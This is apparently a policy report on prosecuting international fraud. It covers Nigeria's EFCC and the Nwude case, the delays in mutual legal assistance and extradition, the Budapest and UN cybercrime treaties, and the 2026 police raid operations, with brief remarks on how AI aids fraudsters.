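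Sakaguchi agreed. Men posing as government officials met him in London and signed a contract that bore the government's name and logo. Emmanuel Nwude, a former director of a Nigerian bank, impersonated the governor of the central bank. The gang asked for money to cover taxes, and kept raising the value of the contract so that more tax was due. Until January 1998, Sakaguchi sent his employer's money from its Cayman Islands branch, much of it in the name of a company in the British Virgin Islands. Ribadu puts the total at over $240 million, or about $7 million a month. UNODC puts it at over $190 million.

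The bank's owners discovered that the money was missing when a Spanish bank wanted to buy their bank. They covered the loss themselves and had lawyers pursue the money, but the Nigerian police investigated only superficially and passed the case to a court that had no power to try it.

The EFCC arrested Nwude and two others between May and July 2003. Nwude's lawyer brought Ribadu £21,000 in cash and admitted his client's guilt in front of a camera hidden in a briefcase. Nwude then came to the office himself, Ribadu writes, and offered half of everything the gang had stolen, but the EFCC detained him.

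The prosecution nearly failed for the same reason as the police case. The EFCC charged the defendants in Abuja in February 2004, but the court accepted their argument that it couldn't try them because the crimes had happened in Lagos and Enugu. Prosecutors had to get permission from the attorney general of Lagos State and start again there in July. The Lagos judge refused bail, as the Abuja court had done, and hurried the case along. Sakaguchi came to Lagos to testify, and the EFCC provided bulletproof cars for the foreign witnesses and sniffer dogs to search the court for explosives. Kidnappers seized a Nigerian bank employee on his way to court to give evidence and took him to jail in a police van, and the EFCC had to get him out. The banks that had handled the stolen money avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay large fines and testify.

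Amaka Anajemba, the widow of a member of the gang, changed her plea to guilty in July 2005. Nwude did the same in November, 16 months after the Lagos case began. Ribadu says the court convicted him of money laundering, but all the convictions UNODC lists for him are for obtaining money by false pretences, under section 419 and the 1995 law. If UNODC is right, the commission won its biggest fraud case with laws that had been available for a decade. The difference was that it now had an agency that wanted to use them, a judge who wouldn't let the defence stall, and victims who felt safe enough to appear in court.

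The court sentenced Nwude to five years in prison and ordered him to pay the victims $110 million. Ribadu writes that Nwude spent two and a half years in jail. If that includes the time before his conviction, he was released around the beginning of 2006, within weeks of pleading guilty. TVC News' *Court jails ex-convict Emmanuel Nwude, two lawyers* reports his release in 2006, which fits that timing, and the recovery of over $50 million of his assets. It gives the sentence as 25 years, possibly by adding up several five-year terms that ran at the same time.

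In March 2026 Nwude went to prison again, for one year. Channels TV's *Court Jails Convicted Fraudster, Nwude, Lawyers For Forgery* (2026) reports that he and two lawyers had forged documents to get back a Lagos property he had forfeited in 2005. Prosecutors had brought the case in March 2018, in a court that specialises in such offences. An appeal by Nwude stalled it for a time, much like the appeals the 2004 amendment had aimed to stop. The forgery case took eight years to try, whereas it had taken 16 months to try the theft of more than $240 million.

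### The results, by Ribadu's count

By June 2008 the EFCC had won 191 convictions for advance-fee fraud. Ribadu writes that it recovered about $750 million from the first big round of arrests and returned the money to foreign victims. The commission also shut down more than 2,000 illegal email operators in its first three months, and had service cut off to more than 2,000 mobile phones and fax machines. In 2006 it secured a new Advance Fee Fraud Act, which was then the only Nigerian criminal law that let prosecutors use digital evidence. FATF took Nigeria off its blacklist in June of that year.

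Compensation benefits victims, but Ribadu's $750 million total is hard to check because he doesn't break it down. The largest case, Banco Noroeste, accounts for perhaps $120 million. The other advance-fee convictions would have to average more than $3 million each to make up the remaining $630 million. UNODC's case record isn't independent support for his account, since parts of it are written in the first person, apparently by the investigators themselves.

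It is even harder to tell whether fraud fell. Ribadu writes that the campaign "severely weakened" advance-fee fraud in Nigeria for a few years and that forged Nigerian documents became much rarer worldwide, but he gives figures only for other crimes. Oil theft fell from about 100,000 barrels a day to under 10,000 within six months, according to the state oil company, and customs revenue rose by more than 200% after raids on smugglers. Nigeria tracked oil and customs duties because the state was losing that money, but nobody seems to have kept a yearly count of foreigners who lost money to fraudsters in Nigeria, then or since. The Transparency International scores Ribadu cites measure perceptions of corruption, not fraud.

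His own evidence also points to displacement. He reports that fraudsters began moving their operations out of Nigeria in 2005, and he counts this among the campaign's achievements. It may have been one for Nigeria, but a victim in Ohio is no better off if the caller has moved to Ghana. Smugglers also changed their routes. After the EFCC tightened the ports, traders landed their goods in Benin and drove them over the border. But some fraudsters were working abroad before the EFCC existed. Smith and colleagues described cells in the United States, Britain, Canada, Hong Kong and Japan in 1999, so the EFCC may have sped up a spread that was happening anyway.

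### After 2007

The commission got into trouble for pursuing politicians, which it had begun to do in earnest in 2005. Obasanjo left office in May 2007. That August the new attorney general, Michael Aondoakaa, argued that the EFCC's power to prosecute was unconstitutional. He failed to remove it, because the law and earlier court rulings supported the commission. In December the EFCC arrested James Ibori, a former state governor and an ally of the new president. A few days later Ribadu's superiors ordered him to attend a year-long training course. Over the following months, most of his team lost their jobs or went to other posts. Gunmen fired at his car twice in 2008, and he fled the country.

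So the fraud campaign lost its leaders because of an unrelated quarrel. The design that Ribadu praises made this easier, because it put investigation, prosecution and financial intelligence in one agency, and opponents who couldn't change the law only had to remove the people at the top. The other features on his list seem to have depended on political cover, and FATF had stopped applying pressure by then.

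### Four thousand convictions a year

TheNigeriaLawyer's *Nigeria Reclaims Global Confidence* reports that FATF acted against Nigeria again in February 2023, putting it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and giving it a 19-point plan to complete. The commission had won 103 convictions in 2015. Ayodele's *EFCC sets record with 4,111 convictions, biggest asset recovery in 2024* reports that it won 4,111 in 2024, more than in any earlier year. FATF (2025) took Nigeria off the list in October 2025, along with South Africa, where West African groups collect and launder much of their money.

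Clifford Chance's *Financial crime enforcement* (2026) gives the commission's totals up to September 2025, and Nwafor's *EFCC recovers N1.233tn, secures 10,872 convictions in 34 months* (2026) gives them up to July 2026. The difference covers the ten months after Nigeria left the list. All these figures include every kind of financial crime.

| Period | Cases filed | Convictions | Convictions a month |
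|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2007 (Ribadu) | not given | over 250 | 4 to 5 |
| October 2023 to September 2025 (Clifford Chance) | 10,525 | 7,503 | 313 |
| October 2025 to July 2026 (by subtraction) | 3,951 | 3,369 | 337 |

The pace of convictions hasn't dropped so far since the pressure ended, and it is about 70 times what it was in Ribadu's day. If convictions alone reduced fraud, the effect of such an increase should be visible by now.

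It is hard to see what the campaign achieved. BusinessDay reports 2,588 arrests for internet fraud in 2024, against 815 for other fraud, the next largest category. Arrest numbers depend on where the EFCC looks as well as on how much crime there is, so fraud may still have fallen. The total may also include the 792 people arrested in a single raid on a Lagos building that December, who would make up nearly a third of it. Global Voices' *Cybercrime schools in Nigeria* (2025) notes that the country ranked fifth in the first World Cybercrime Index in 2024, behind Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States. The article also describes informal schools that teach fraud, often to children, so newly trained fraudsters may be replacing those who are convicted.

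Some foreign victims do get justice. In October 2026 an Abuja court sentenced a man to seven years in prison and ordered him to repay $205,238 to an American, Premium Times' *Nigeria* (2026) reports. He had used a fake notice of a government contract, much as Nwude's gang did thirty years earlier. Direct contact between police forces has also survived. *FBI commends Olukoyede, EFCC for support in tackling sextortion, cybercrimes* (Obi, 2026) reports that the FBI's director thanked the EFCC for arresting two men who went to the United States in August to face charges of sexual extortion. The first US charges against them dated from 2023, so extradition was slow even though the two countries cooperated.

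### Does pressure on a source country still work?

Outside pressure seems to have pushed Nigeria to prosecute twice. The timing isn't proof, since Nigeria had a reforming president in 2001 and the EFCC got a new chairman in 2023, and those changes could also explain the prosecutions. But the mechanism makes sense, because fraud against foreigners does a government little harm until other countries impose consequences for it. That holds whether a person or a machine writes the messages.

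AI does make prosecutions less likely to reduce fraud. FATF's lists put pressure on countries, so they work only when fraud can be attributed to a country. The fraudsters of the 1990s needed Nigerian letterheads, contacts and a story about Nigerian oil money. A group of five or six with a language model needs none of this, and can write to victims in languages that no member speaks. If one government cracks down, such a group has less to leave behind than a call centre and more places to go. Those who stay are easier to replace, because a newcomer with a chatbot can skip much of what the fraud schools teach.

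Ribadu's money-laundering charge holds up better against AI-enabled fraud because it never depended on proving who wrote a letter. Houses and cars gave away the big fraudsters of 2003, and groups operating from South Africa still send much of their profit home to Nigeria. A fraudster who leaves everything in cryptocurrency or in a third country would be harder to catch this way, though most people eventually want to spend the money where they live.

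That is a reason to put pressure at the same time on several of the places where the money lands, instead of on the one country with the worst reputation. It is also a reason to measure success differently. Nigeria left both lists by improving its controls on money laundering, without having to show that fewer foreigners were losing money. Reviewers could start by asking how much a country has returned to foreign victims each year, a figure the EFCC should be able to produce from its own court orders.

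## Why is it slow to get evidence and suspects from another country?

Nigeria's biggest fraud prosecution depended on foreign witnesses willing to fly in and foreign police who would answer a phone call. Investigators can arrange that for a few large cases, but for the rest they need formal procedures, which can take months at each step.

The main way to get evidence from another country is mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. Without it, a detective in Oslo cannot make a company in California hand over a customer's messages.

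### One romance fraud, two requests

Suppose a woman in Norway sends $20,000 to a man she met on a dating site. He says he is an engineer on an oil rig, but he lives in Lagos, and his email and messaging accounts are with companies in California. Norway can prosecute him even though he has never been there, because the loss happened in Norway. Other places have similar rules. Smith and colleagues gave the example of Victoria, Australia, where courts could try a Nigerian living in the United States for deceiving a Victorian into paying money into an overseas account.

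The Norwegian police first have to stop the data from disappearing. Norway, the United States and Nigeria belong to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime and electronic evidence. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, 82 countries have joined it, many outside Europe. Members must staff a contact point day and night and preserve data for each other for at least 60 days. So the American company can quickly freeze a copy of the account, but it doesn't send that copy to Norway. US law lets companies voluntarily give foreign police basic account details, but not the messages.

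To get the messages, a Norwegian prosecutor writes a formal request that sets out the facts, the offence and the records wanted, and has it translated if necessary. The request goes to Norway's central authority, the office that handles such requests, and from there to the Office of International Affairs in the US Department of Justice. Lawyers there check whether the facts amount to "probable cause", meaning good reason to believe the account contains evidence of a crime. Many legal systems have a lower standard, so the lawyers often have to send questions back. Once they are satisfied, a US prosecutor applies to a federal judge for a warrant and serves it on the company. Officials then remove anything outside the warrant and send the rest back through the same two offices.

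Published figures give the total time a request takes, without breaking it down by stage. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average, and some took much longer. The committee of states that oversees the Budapest Convention reported in 2014 that requests normally took 6 to 24 months and that investigators gave up on many of them. Both figures are more than ten years old and cover all kinds of crime, not just fraud.

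A newer treaty, the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, comes closest to setting a timetable for each stage, though it was not yet in force when the Council of Europe last counted its members. The UK government's *Second Additional Protocol To The Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) reproduces the text, which says a state that receives a complete request should try to serve the order on the company within 45 days. The company then has 20 days to produce subscriber information (the customer's name, address and payment details) or 45 days for traffic data (records of who contacted whom, and when). Even under the protocol, then, the process can take about two to three months, and it doesn't cover the messages themselves.

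The woman's case also needs a second request. The American records might show that the man logged in through a Nigerian mobile network and gave a Nigerian phone number. Norway would then have to ask Nigeria's attorney general for records from the phone company and the bank, which it couldn't do earlier because it didn't know which company to name. At ten months each, the two requests take 20 months, before anyone is arrested. When Norway makes the first request, it can also ask for the records of the account that received her money, since she knows the account number.

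Police therefore do much of this work informally. *Consumer Remedies and Redress* (Sini, 2020), a presentation by the head of the EFCC's advance-fee fraud section in Lagos, describes the section's work with the United States, Britain and Germany as "police to police" requests. British and German officers also had a presence in Nigeria. Police can pass on what they already hold or can lawfully find out, which is often enough to identify a suspect. But a foreign officer's request can't force a company to disclose a customer's messages, and a court may not accept material that came without the proper paperwork. The commission was still complaining about the formal channels in September 2025, when its chairman listed differences between national laws and poor information sharing among the obstacles and said criminals could move money across several borders within minutes (EFCC, 2025).

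### Refusals, and cases that nobody pursues

A state can also refuse to help if the conduct is not a crime in both countries, a rule called dual criminality. Courts usually compare the conduct, not the name of the offence, so the rule seldom protects someone who has lied to a victim for money. It can protect others involved in the fraud, because a country might not punish someone who lends out a bank account without asking why or trades cryptocurrency without a licence. Many countries also have no general crime of conspiracy, so prosecutors there must find an equivalent, such as membership of a criminal organisation.

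The Budapest Convention also lets a state refuse a request if it considers the offence political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Human-rights law can block requests too. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland couldn't send a Taiwanese man to China, where he was wanted over a large telephone fraud, because he risked ill-treatment in prison there. By then he had spent about five years in Polish detention. The judges may have had good reason to protect him, but the victims did not see the alleged fraud go to trial.

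In most cases nobody asks the other country for evidence or a suspect, because the loss is too small. The threshold comes from limited staff time rather than the law. Treaties generally define a serious crime by its maximum sentence, and a fraud of $500 can carry the same maximum as one of $500,000. In the late 1980s Australia passed laws on mutual assistance, extradition and the proceeds of crime that removed many of the legal obstacles. Yet Smith and colleagues wrote in 1999 that cost and delay still made some cross-border prosecutions "practically impossible". The Australian Federal Police had collected about 250,000 advance-fee letters over two years, and few prosecutions had followed.

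A request to another country costs about the same whether the victim lost $500, the median in Gallup's American survey, or their life savings. The obvious remedy is to combine cases. Twenty Norwegians who lost money to the same group have a case worth pursuing. One victim in each of twenty countries might too, if anyone noticed that their cases were linked, but usually nobody does because each victim reports to a different police force or doesn't report at all.

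### Fetching Zheng Zhao

A prosecutor who has the evidence still needs the defendant, and extradition is the formal process by which one state surrenders a suspect to another. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026) reports that Zheng Zhao appeared in a California court on 23 October 2026 after the Netherlands extradited him.

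Prosecutors allege that Zhao laundered money for scam centres in Cambodia that had drawn Americans into fake cryptocurrency investments. Accomplices in the United States collected the money through shell companies and sent more than $36.9 million to one account at Deltec Bank in the Bahamas. Zhao and others allegedly had the bank convert the money into Tether, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar, and send it to a wallet in Cambodia.

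Greig (2026), in *Dutch police extradite Chinese national accused of laundering Cambodian investment scam funds*, reports that prosecutors charged Zhao in August 2025, so it took 14 months to get him to court, including any time spent finding him. Under Dutch procedure, a court decides whether the treaty with the requesting country allows extradition, the suspect can appeal to the Supreme Court on points of law, and the justice minister then makes the final decision. The suspect can also ask a civil court to block the minister's order. Each step gives the suspect a chance to object, so a fair extradition can't be very fast.

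Investigators had identified 174 American victims, who lost an average of about $212,000 each, more than 400 times Gallup's median loss. Small frauds are rarely combined into a case like this. Eight other people had already pleaded guilty, and two of them were sentenced to 51 and 46 months. But the group's role was to move the money, most of which went to scam-centre leaders in the Cambodian city of Sihanoukville, Greig reports. Extraditing a launderer from the Netherlands doesn't bring those leaders any closer to court.

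Extradition from West Africa also works, often under very old treaties. The US treaties with Nigeria and Ghana date from 1931, when Britain signed on behalf of its colonies. In August 2025 Ghana extradited three men to New York, where prosecutors accused them of belonging to a group that stole more than $100 million through romance frauds and fake business emails. Nigeria extradited the two sextortion suspects a year later, about three years after the first charges.

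Investigators sometimes avoid extradition proceedings by waiting for a suspect to travel. In 2019 the FBI arrested Obinwanne Okeke, a Nigerian businessman who ran an email fraud, while he was visiting the United States. Sini credits the arrest to liaison between the EFCC and the FBI. In 2020 Dubai police arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian who showed off his wealth on Instagram as Hushpuppi. The United Arab Emirates handed him to the FBI less than a month later, without an extradition hearing. The transfer was quick because Abbas had no chance to contest it, which makes it a poor model for ordinary cases.

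### States that keep their own citizens

Zhao could have avoided all this by staying in China, because Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. Russia also refuses to extradite its nationals, as does Brazil with narrow exceptions. France and Germany refuse to extradite theirs to countries outside Europe. The United States, Britain, Nigeria and Ghana have no such ban. Whether a suspect is extradited can therefore depend more on their nationality and location than on the evidence.

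Several countries may want the same suspect, as happened with Cambodia's scam centres. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the China-born chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with wire fraud conspiracy. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China rather than to the United States. In June it also sent Liu Ren to China. CNA's *Cambodia scam centre leader extradited to China* (2026) reports that in 2016 Liu founded the Jin Bei Group, an operator of "telecom fraud parks". *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* (Zhang, 2026) describes Liu as a top associate of Chen's. The Chinese police accused him of running online gambling platforms that aggressively sought Chinese customers.

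China may well punish both men severely. But American victims have no control over which crimes Chinese prosecutors choose, and an American court is now very unlikely to try Chen. The Budapest Convention and the new UN treaty address this problem by requiring a state that won't surrender its own citizen to pass the case to its own prosecutors when the requesting state asks, a rule often called "extradite or prosecute". The requesting state then has to send its evidence, through mutual legal assistance, to a prosecutor whose own public wasn't harmed.

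Extradition may become harder as AI spreads. Many scam operations recruit abroad because they need people who can write to foreigners in their own languages. Scammers who can do this with a chatbot have less need to leave their home countries, some of which don't extradite their citizens.

### What the agreements speed up

Governments have tried to shorten these procedures with several agreements, each of which speeds up a different part.

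The Budapest Convention mainly speeds up the preservation of electronic evidence. Its members can share such evidence of any crime, but its fraud offence covers tampering with data or computer systems, so it doesn't cover someone who lies to a victim on WhatsApp.

The Second Additional Protocol would speed up the next steps. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists its tools: direct requests to foreign service providers for subscriber information and to registrars for web address owners' details, faster cooperation in emergencies, joint investigation teams and video conferencing. Video could matter a great deal in fraud cases, since a victim could give evidence from home instead of flying to Lagos and travelling in a bulletproof car. Fifty-two states have signed the protocol. eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*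 dates Serbia's and Japan's ratifications to 2023, and Hungary and Costa Rica followed in 2026, making four by August. The protocol comes into force about three months after the fifth ratification. Ghana has signed but not ratified, and Nigeria hasn't signed.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would extend cooperation to states that never joined the Budapest Convention, such as China and Russia. Its fraud offence is also better than Budapest's, because it covers deceiving a person through a computer system as well as tampering with the system. But Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories and only three of the 40 ratifications the convention needs to take effect. The United States hasn't signed. Cambodia, Laos, Nigeria and Ghana have signed but not ratified. Myanmar, where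 KK Park is located, is missing from the July list in the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. It is also missing from the signatures added up to the end of September in *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, from the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

Even the three states that have ratified the convention attached conditions. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, the Dutch version of that database, records that Azerbaijan will use the convention as a legal basis for extradition. Vietnam will do so only with states that do the same. It also declared that the convention doesn't apply directly in Vietnamese law, and that it will implement the provisions through agreements with other states and reciprocity. Qatar opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, but not the one on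 fraud.

Agreements under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 remove the most steps. They let a partner country's authorities send an order for messages straight to an American company, without the US Department of Justice or an American judge reviewing each one. Britain's agreement has been in force since October 2022 and Australia's since January 2024. The US government told Congress that British authorities had sent more than 20,000 requests by October 2024, but over 99% were for live interception. A detective on the Norwegian woman's case would want the old messages, and Norway has no such agreement. Partner countries must also satisfy the United States about their legal protections, so Nigeria and Cambodia are unlikely to qualify soon.

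Consumer agencies cooperate through looser arrangements. Around the end of 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) updated a 2013 memorandum with the EFCC and Nigeria's consumer commission. The memorandum sets up a joint committee to organise training and help with particular investigations. It also supports econsumer.gov, a website that agencies from 40 countries run for victims to report international scams. The memorandum is voluntary and changes no law in either country, so it can't compel a bank or phone company to do anything. It is useful because it helps link complaints, and prosecutors won't look at small losses until they are linked.

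| Instrument | What it speeds up | Status | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Preserving data | In force, 82 parties | Party |
| Second Additional Protocol | Getting subscriber and traffic data, video evidence | 4 of the 5 ratifications needed, August 2026 | Not signed |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Sharing evidence and extraditing where no other treaty applies | 3 of the 40 ratifications needed, December 2026 | Signed, not ratified |
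| CLOUD Act agreements | Getting messages from US companies | In force for Britain and Australia | No agreement |
| FTC memorandum | Sharing complaints and leads | Operating, voluntary | Partner |

Each agreement either excludes an important country or covers only part of the work. The quickest one helps police in two rich countries where victims live, and the broadest isn't in force. In October 2026, eight countries and the EU signed a new treaty on confiscating criminal assets (Council of Europe, 2026).

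### Is the UN convention too dangerous to use against fraud?

The UN Cybercrime Convention began as a Russian proposal, and its critics have always suspected that fighting fraud wasn't its main purpose. Its members will have to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes criticism that severely could ask other states for a critic's messages. Privacy protections depend largely on each state's own law. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, warn of direct consequences for privacy, free expression and due process. They add that governments still haven't agreed how far civil society groups may take part in the meetings that will oversee the treaty.

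The convention's defenders can point to its text, which lets a state refuse a request that it has good reason to believe is aimed at someone's political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. The text also rules out any reading that would permit the suppression of human rights. The UN's treaty on organised crime has used the same four-year threshold for over twenty years. Meduza compares the convention with Russia's surveillance law and finds that the convention doesn't oblige states to store everybody's communications. They only have to be able to help with individual requests, and the Budapest Convention also obliges its members to be able to intercept traffic.

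Other defenders argue that countries need the UN convention. When it opened for signature, the UN secretary-general called it a promise that no country would be "left defenceless" (Mishra, 2025, *Sixty-Five Nations Sign First UN Treaty To Fight Cybercrime*). Agusman and Rosandry (2026, *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*) want Indonesia, which signed in September, to ratify before criminal syndicates get further ahead of the law. The argument is strongest in South East Asia, where the scam centres are and few governments belong to the Budapest Convention.

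The right to refuse protects people when a bad request goes to Norway or Canada, whose officials would probably use it. It does little for a dissident when he or his data is in a state friendly to the government pursuing him, because that state would not want to refuse. Friendly governments can already help each other without a treaty. The convention would make such help more routine and respectable, which is a real harm but a smaller one than some critics suggest.

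Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider a supplementary protocol, and Anjum and Abdalla describe drafts that would go much further. Russia's includes extremism, offences about historical content and a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. China's would criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI, and could make advertising, payment and technical firms liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. The EU wants evidence of a gap before anyone adds offences, and Britain, Norway and New Zealand have made similar arguments.

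The sceptics have the better case on AI-enabled fraud. Using a cloned voice to trick someone out of money is already fraud, and the convention's wording applies whatever technology the offender uses. A new AI offence wouldn't get the Norwegian police their evidence any sooner, but it would give governments another reason to ask for information about what people have written.

### Has joining a treaty changed any outcomes?

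The Council of Europe says that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to prosecutions or court decisions, because police powers stop at national borders and the evidence is often in another country. It gives this as the reason for the new protocol. The small share is discouraging more than twenty years after the original convention, but it doesn't prove that the convention failed, since the share might have been even smaller without it.

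Nigeria's conviction figures can't show whether joining the Budapest Convention helped. Nigeria joined in July 2022, not long before the EFCC's record run of convictions, but the grey-listing and the new chairman came in the same period, and many of the convictions needed no foreign evidence. We also can't learn much about the cybercrime treaties from Zhao's case, because the United States and the Netherlands have had their own extradition treaty since 1980.

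A fair test would compare how long the same kinds of request took before and after a country joined, and how many ended in a charge. Central authorities log the dates when requests arrive and leave. Publishing the median time for each stage would show whether the delay comes from drafting, the receiving ministry's queue, the courts or the companies, so governments could fix the slowest stage first.

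### Ten months against twenty days

With templates like those behind the E-ZPass texts, a gang can set up a campaign in days. If it abandons each one after 20 days, it can run 15 of them during a single ten-month request. Fraudsters often changed their names and addresses before AI, but AI makes this mismatch in speed worse by cutting the work of starting again. Writing a new profile, life story and set of messages in Norwegian now takes very little time.

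AI can also make the evidence a request brings back less useful. Subscriber information, which the new protocol would deliver fastest, is only useful if it leads to a person. If the offender used AI to invent a face and identity document when opening the account, Norway may wait months for the name of somebody who doesn't exist. Login records and payments are harder to fake. Records held by AI companies could help too, but many of those companies are also abroad, so the police would have to go through the same slow process to get them.

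Treaties can shorten the wait, but not to 20 days, because judges need time to read warrant applications and suspects need time to contest extradition. Mutual legal assistance therefore won't stop a campaign while it's running. Emergency requests to banks, or police operations inside the country, are better suited to that. Mutual legal assistance can still help convict people who stay in business for years. Fake profiles are easy to replace, but a bank that will take $36.9 million from American shell companies and turn it into cryptocurrency is harder to find. Anyone who arranges that also leaves records that will still exist when the request arrives.

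## Do raids and mass arrests reduce fraud?

Police can interrupt a fraud by raiding the building where the fraudsters work. In 2026 they did so on a large scale, often in joint operations that also shut down bank accounts and social media profiles. These operations freed thousands of people from forced labour, but there is little evidence that they reduced fraud. The best evidence that a raid can reduce fraud comes from a case near Mumbai ten years ago.

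### How police put a joint operation together

INTERPOL cannot arrest anyone. It passes information between national police forces, which act under their own laws. Its largest anti-fraud operation, First Light, has run since 2014 with funding from China's Ministry of Public Security (INTERPOL, *USD 257 million seized in global police crackdown against online scams*). The latest edition ran from 15 January to 30 April 2026 and involved 97 countries and territories (INTERPOL, *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*, 2026).

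First Light began with police pooling intelligence. GDN Online reports that they analysed 152,808 cases. Pooling lets police link small losses that nobody would pursue one at a time and produces a list of targets. When a suspect may be abroad, police can ask INTERPOL for a notice, which alerts all its members, or send a diffusion to the countries they choose. First Light led to 99 of these alerts.

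Police then raid premises, arrest people and take phones and computers. Ideally they raid linked sites at the same time, since call centre staff who hear of a raid elsewhere can wipe their devices in minutes. First Light's raids were spread over more than three months, though. Police also ask banks to block accounts, and can use an INTERPOL channel called I-GRIP to have a foreign payment held. Singapore and Oman used it to stop $6.6 million that criminals had obtained from a Singapore commodities trader by posing as its supplier.

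The operations led by the United States also involve technology companies. IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) is an official account of a "Disruption Week" held in Washington from 18 to 21 May. Federal investigators gave companies including Apple, Google, Meta and SpaceX information about specific targets in South East Asia. The companies checked it against their own records, shared their findings with each other, and cut off customers who had broken their terms of service. They did this voluntarily, without waiting for a court order. A company can therefore close a scammer's account within days of a tip, while a foreign detective may wait ten months to read the messages in it.

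### The 2026 operations

| Operation | Dates | People | Money | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Light (INTERPOL) | January to April 2026 | 5,811 arrests | $293 million intercepted | 31,014 bank accounts blocked |
| Jackal IV (INTERPOL) | November 2025 to June 2026 | 58 arrests | not given | 263 suspects identified |
| Disruption Week, South East Asia (US-led) | May 2026 | 7 arrests | $3.8 million frozen | 1.4 million social media and email accounts disrupted |
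| Joint Disruption Week, West Africa (US and UK) | October 2026, with raids from September | 28 arrests, 117 trafficking victims rescued | $11 million "freezable" | 3.7 million Meta accounts, groups and pages removed |
| US surge | 6 March to 24 November 2026 | over 800 defendants | nearly $17 billion seized | 30 people extradited |

First Light has grown since 2024, when 61 countries took part and police made 3,950 arrests, according to Digital Money Box's *Interpol Disrupts Scam Networks*. Most of the growth came from more countries joining. Arrests per country fell slightly, from 65 to 60, and the money intercepted rose only from $257 million to $293 million.

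InternetUA's *Інтерпол заарештував 5811 осіб та розкрив схеми відмивання криптовалют на мільйони доларів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes individual cases that vary widely. Police in Eswatini arrested 82 people and seized a replica of a Brazilian police station, with uniforms and signs, which the gang had used to pose as Brazil's federal police on video calls. In Thailand, a 20-year-old suspect's cryptocurrency wallet had handled $122.5 million in ten months. In Macao, officers giving a public talk about fraud discovered that an audience member was being defrauded and stopped the person from sending almost $372,000.

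Operation Jackal IV targeted Black Axe and similar West African groups in 22 countries. TechSpot's *Interpol's latest crackdown targeted the global network behind West African cyber-scams* (2026) reports raids on seven places in South Africa where teams were defrauding English-speaking retirees. In Argentina, investigators identified about 200 people in a network that allegedly supplied the West African gangs with web addresses and laundered their money, and police arrested 17 of them. The operation led to 58 arrests in eight months, which is few compared with First Light, but arresting a supplier to many gangs may reduce fraud more than arresting a room full of callers.

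October's Joint Disruption Week also concentrated on West Africa. *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (Starks, 2026) lists agencies from Nigeria, Ghana, Britain and the United States among the participants, who met in London. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) counts 15 technology companies, including OpenAI. Meta removed the 3.7 million accounts, groups and pages, most of which had targeted people in the United States and Britain. That total is small by comparison with the hundreds of millions of fake Facebook accounts that Meta's transparency reports count as removed in a typical quarter. It would help more to know how many of the removed accounts had been talking to a victim. Investigators had found the $11 million but not yet frozen it, and an FBI official told reporters that finding it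 was "the easy part".

The US total of over 800 defendants combines new charges, extraditions, guilty verdicts and sentences since President Trump ordered the crackdown on 6 March, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026). It is therefore not a count of arrests, and would include someone charged in 2024 and sentenced in May. Not all the cases are international, either. *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026) describes gang members in Georgia prisons who allegedly used smuggled phones to demand fines from strangers for missing jury duty.

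### What makes up the FBI's $17 billion?

The $17 billion figure is for seizures under Operation Blackout, the FBI's campaign against scam centres. FBI director Kash Patel gave it to senators in September without a breakdown, as IANS's *FBI says it seized $17 billion in scam raids* (2026) notes. In May the FBI had put the total at a record $8 billion, almost all of it from one hoard of bitcoin that prosecutors tied to Chen Zhi of Cambodia's Prince Group, according to ProPakistani's *FBI Seizes Record $8 billion in Crypto in Global Scam Crackdown* (2026).

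The total probably doubled because the FBI changed the bitcoin price it used. When the US Department of Justice went to court to claim the 127,271 bitcoin in October 2025, they were worth about $15 billion. By mid-2026 they were worth just over $8 billion, O'Donoghue reports. At the older price, other seizures would have to total only about $2 billion for the FBI to reach $17 billion. The department's *Scam Center Strike Force* page lists $1.08 billion in restrained cryptocurrency, which would cover about half of that. At the mid-2026 price, other seizures would have to total about $9 billion, and the FBI has never described any on that scale.

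If this is right, nearly nine-tenths of the $17 billion comes from one case that began before the surge. That money didn't come from raiding a scam centre either, since Chen was still at large when prosecutors filed their claim.

Two of the other Blackout numbers are hard to interpret too. Patel told the senators that the FBI and its partners had raided five compounds, four in South East Asia and one in the Middle East. Ten weeks later the FBI claimed more than 29 dismantled compounds. It may have raided many more that autumn, or it may have started counting sites that local police closed with its help.

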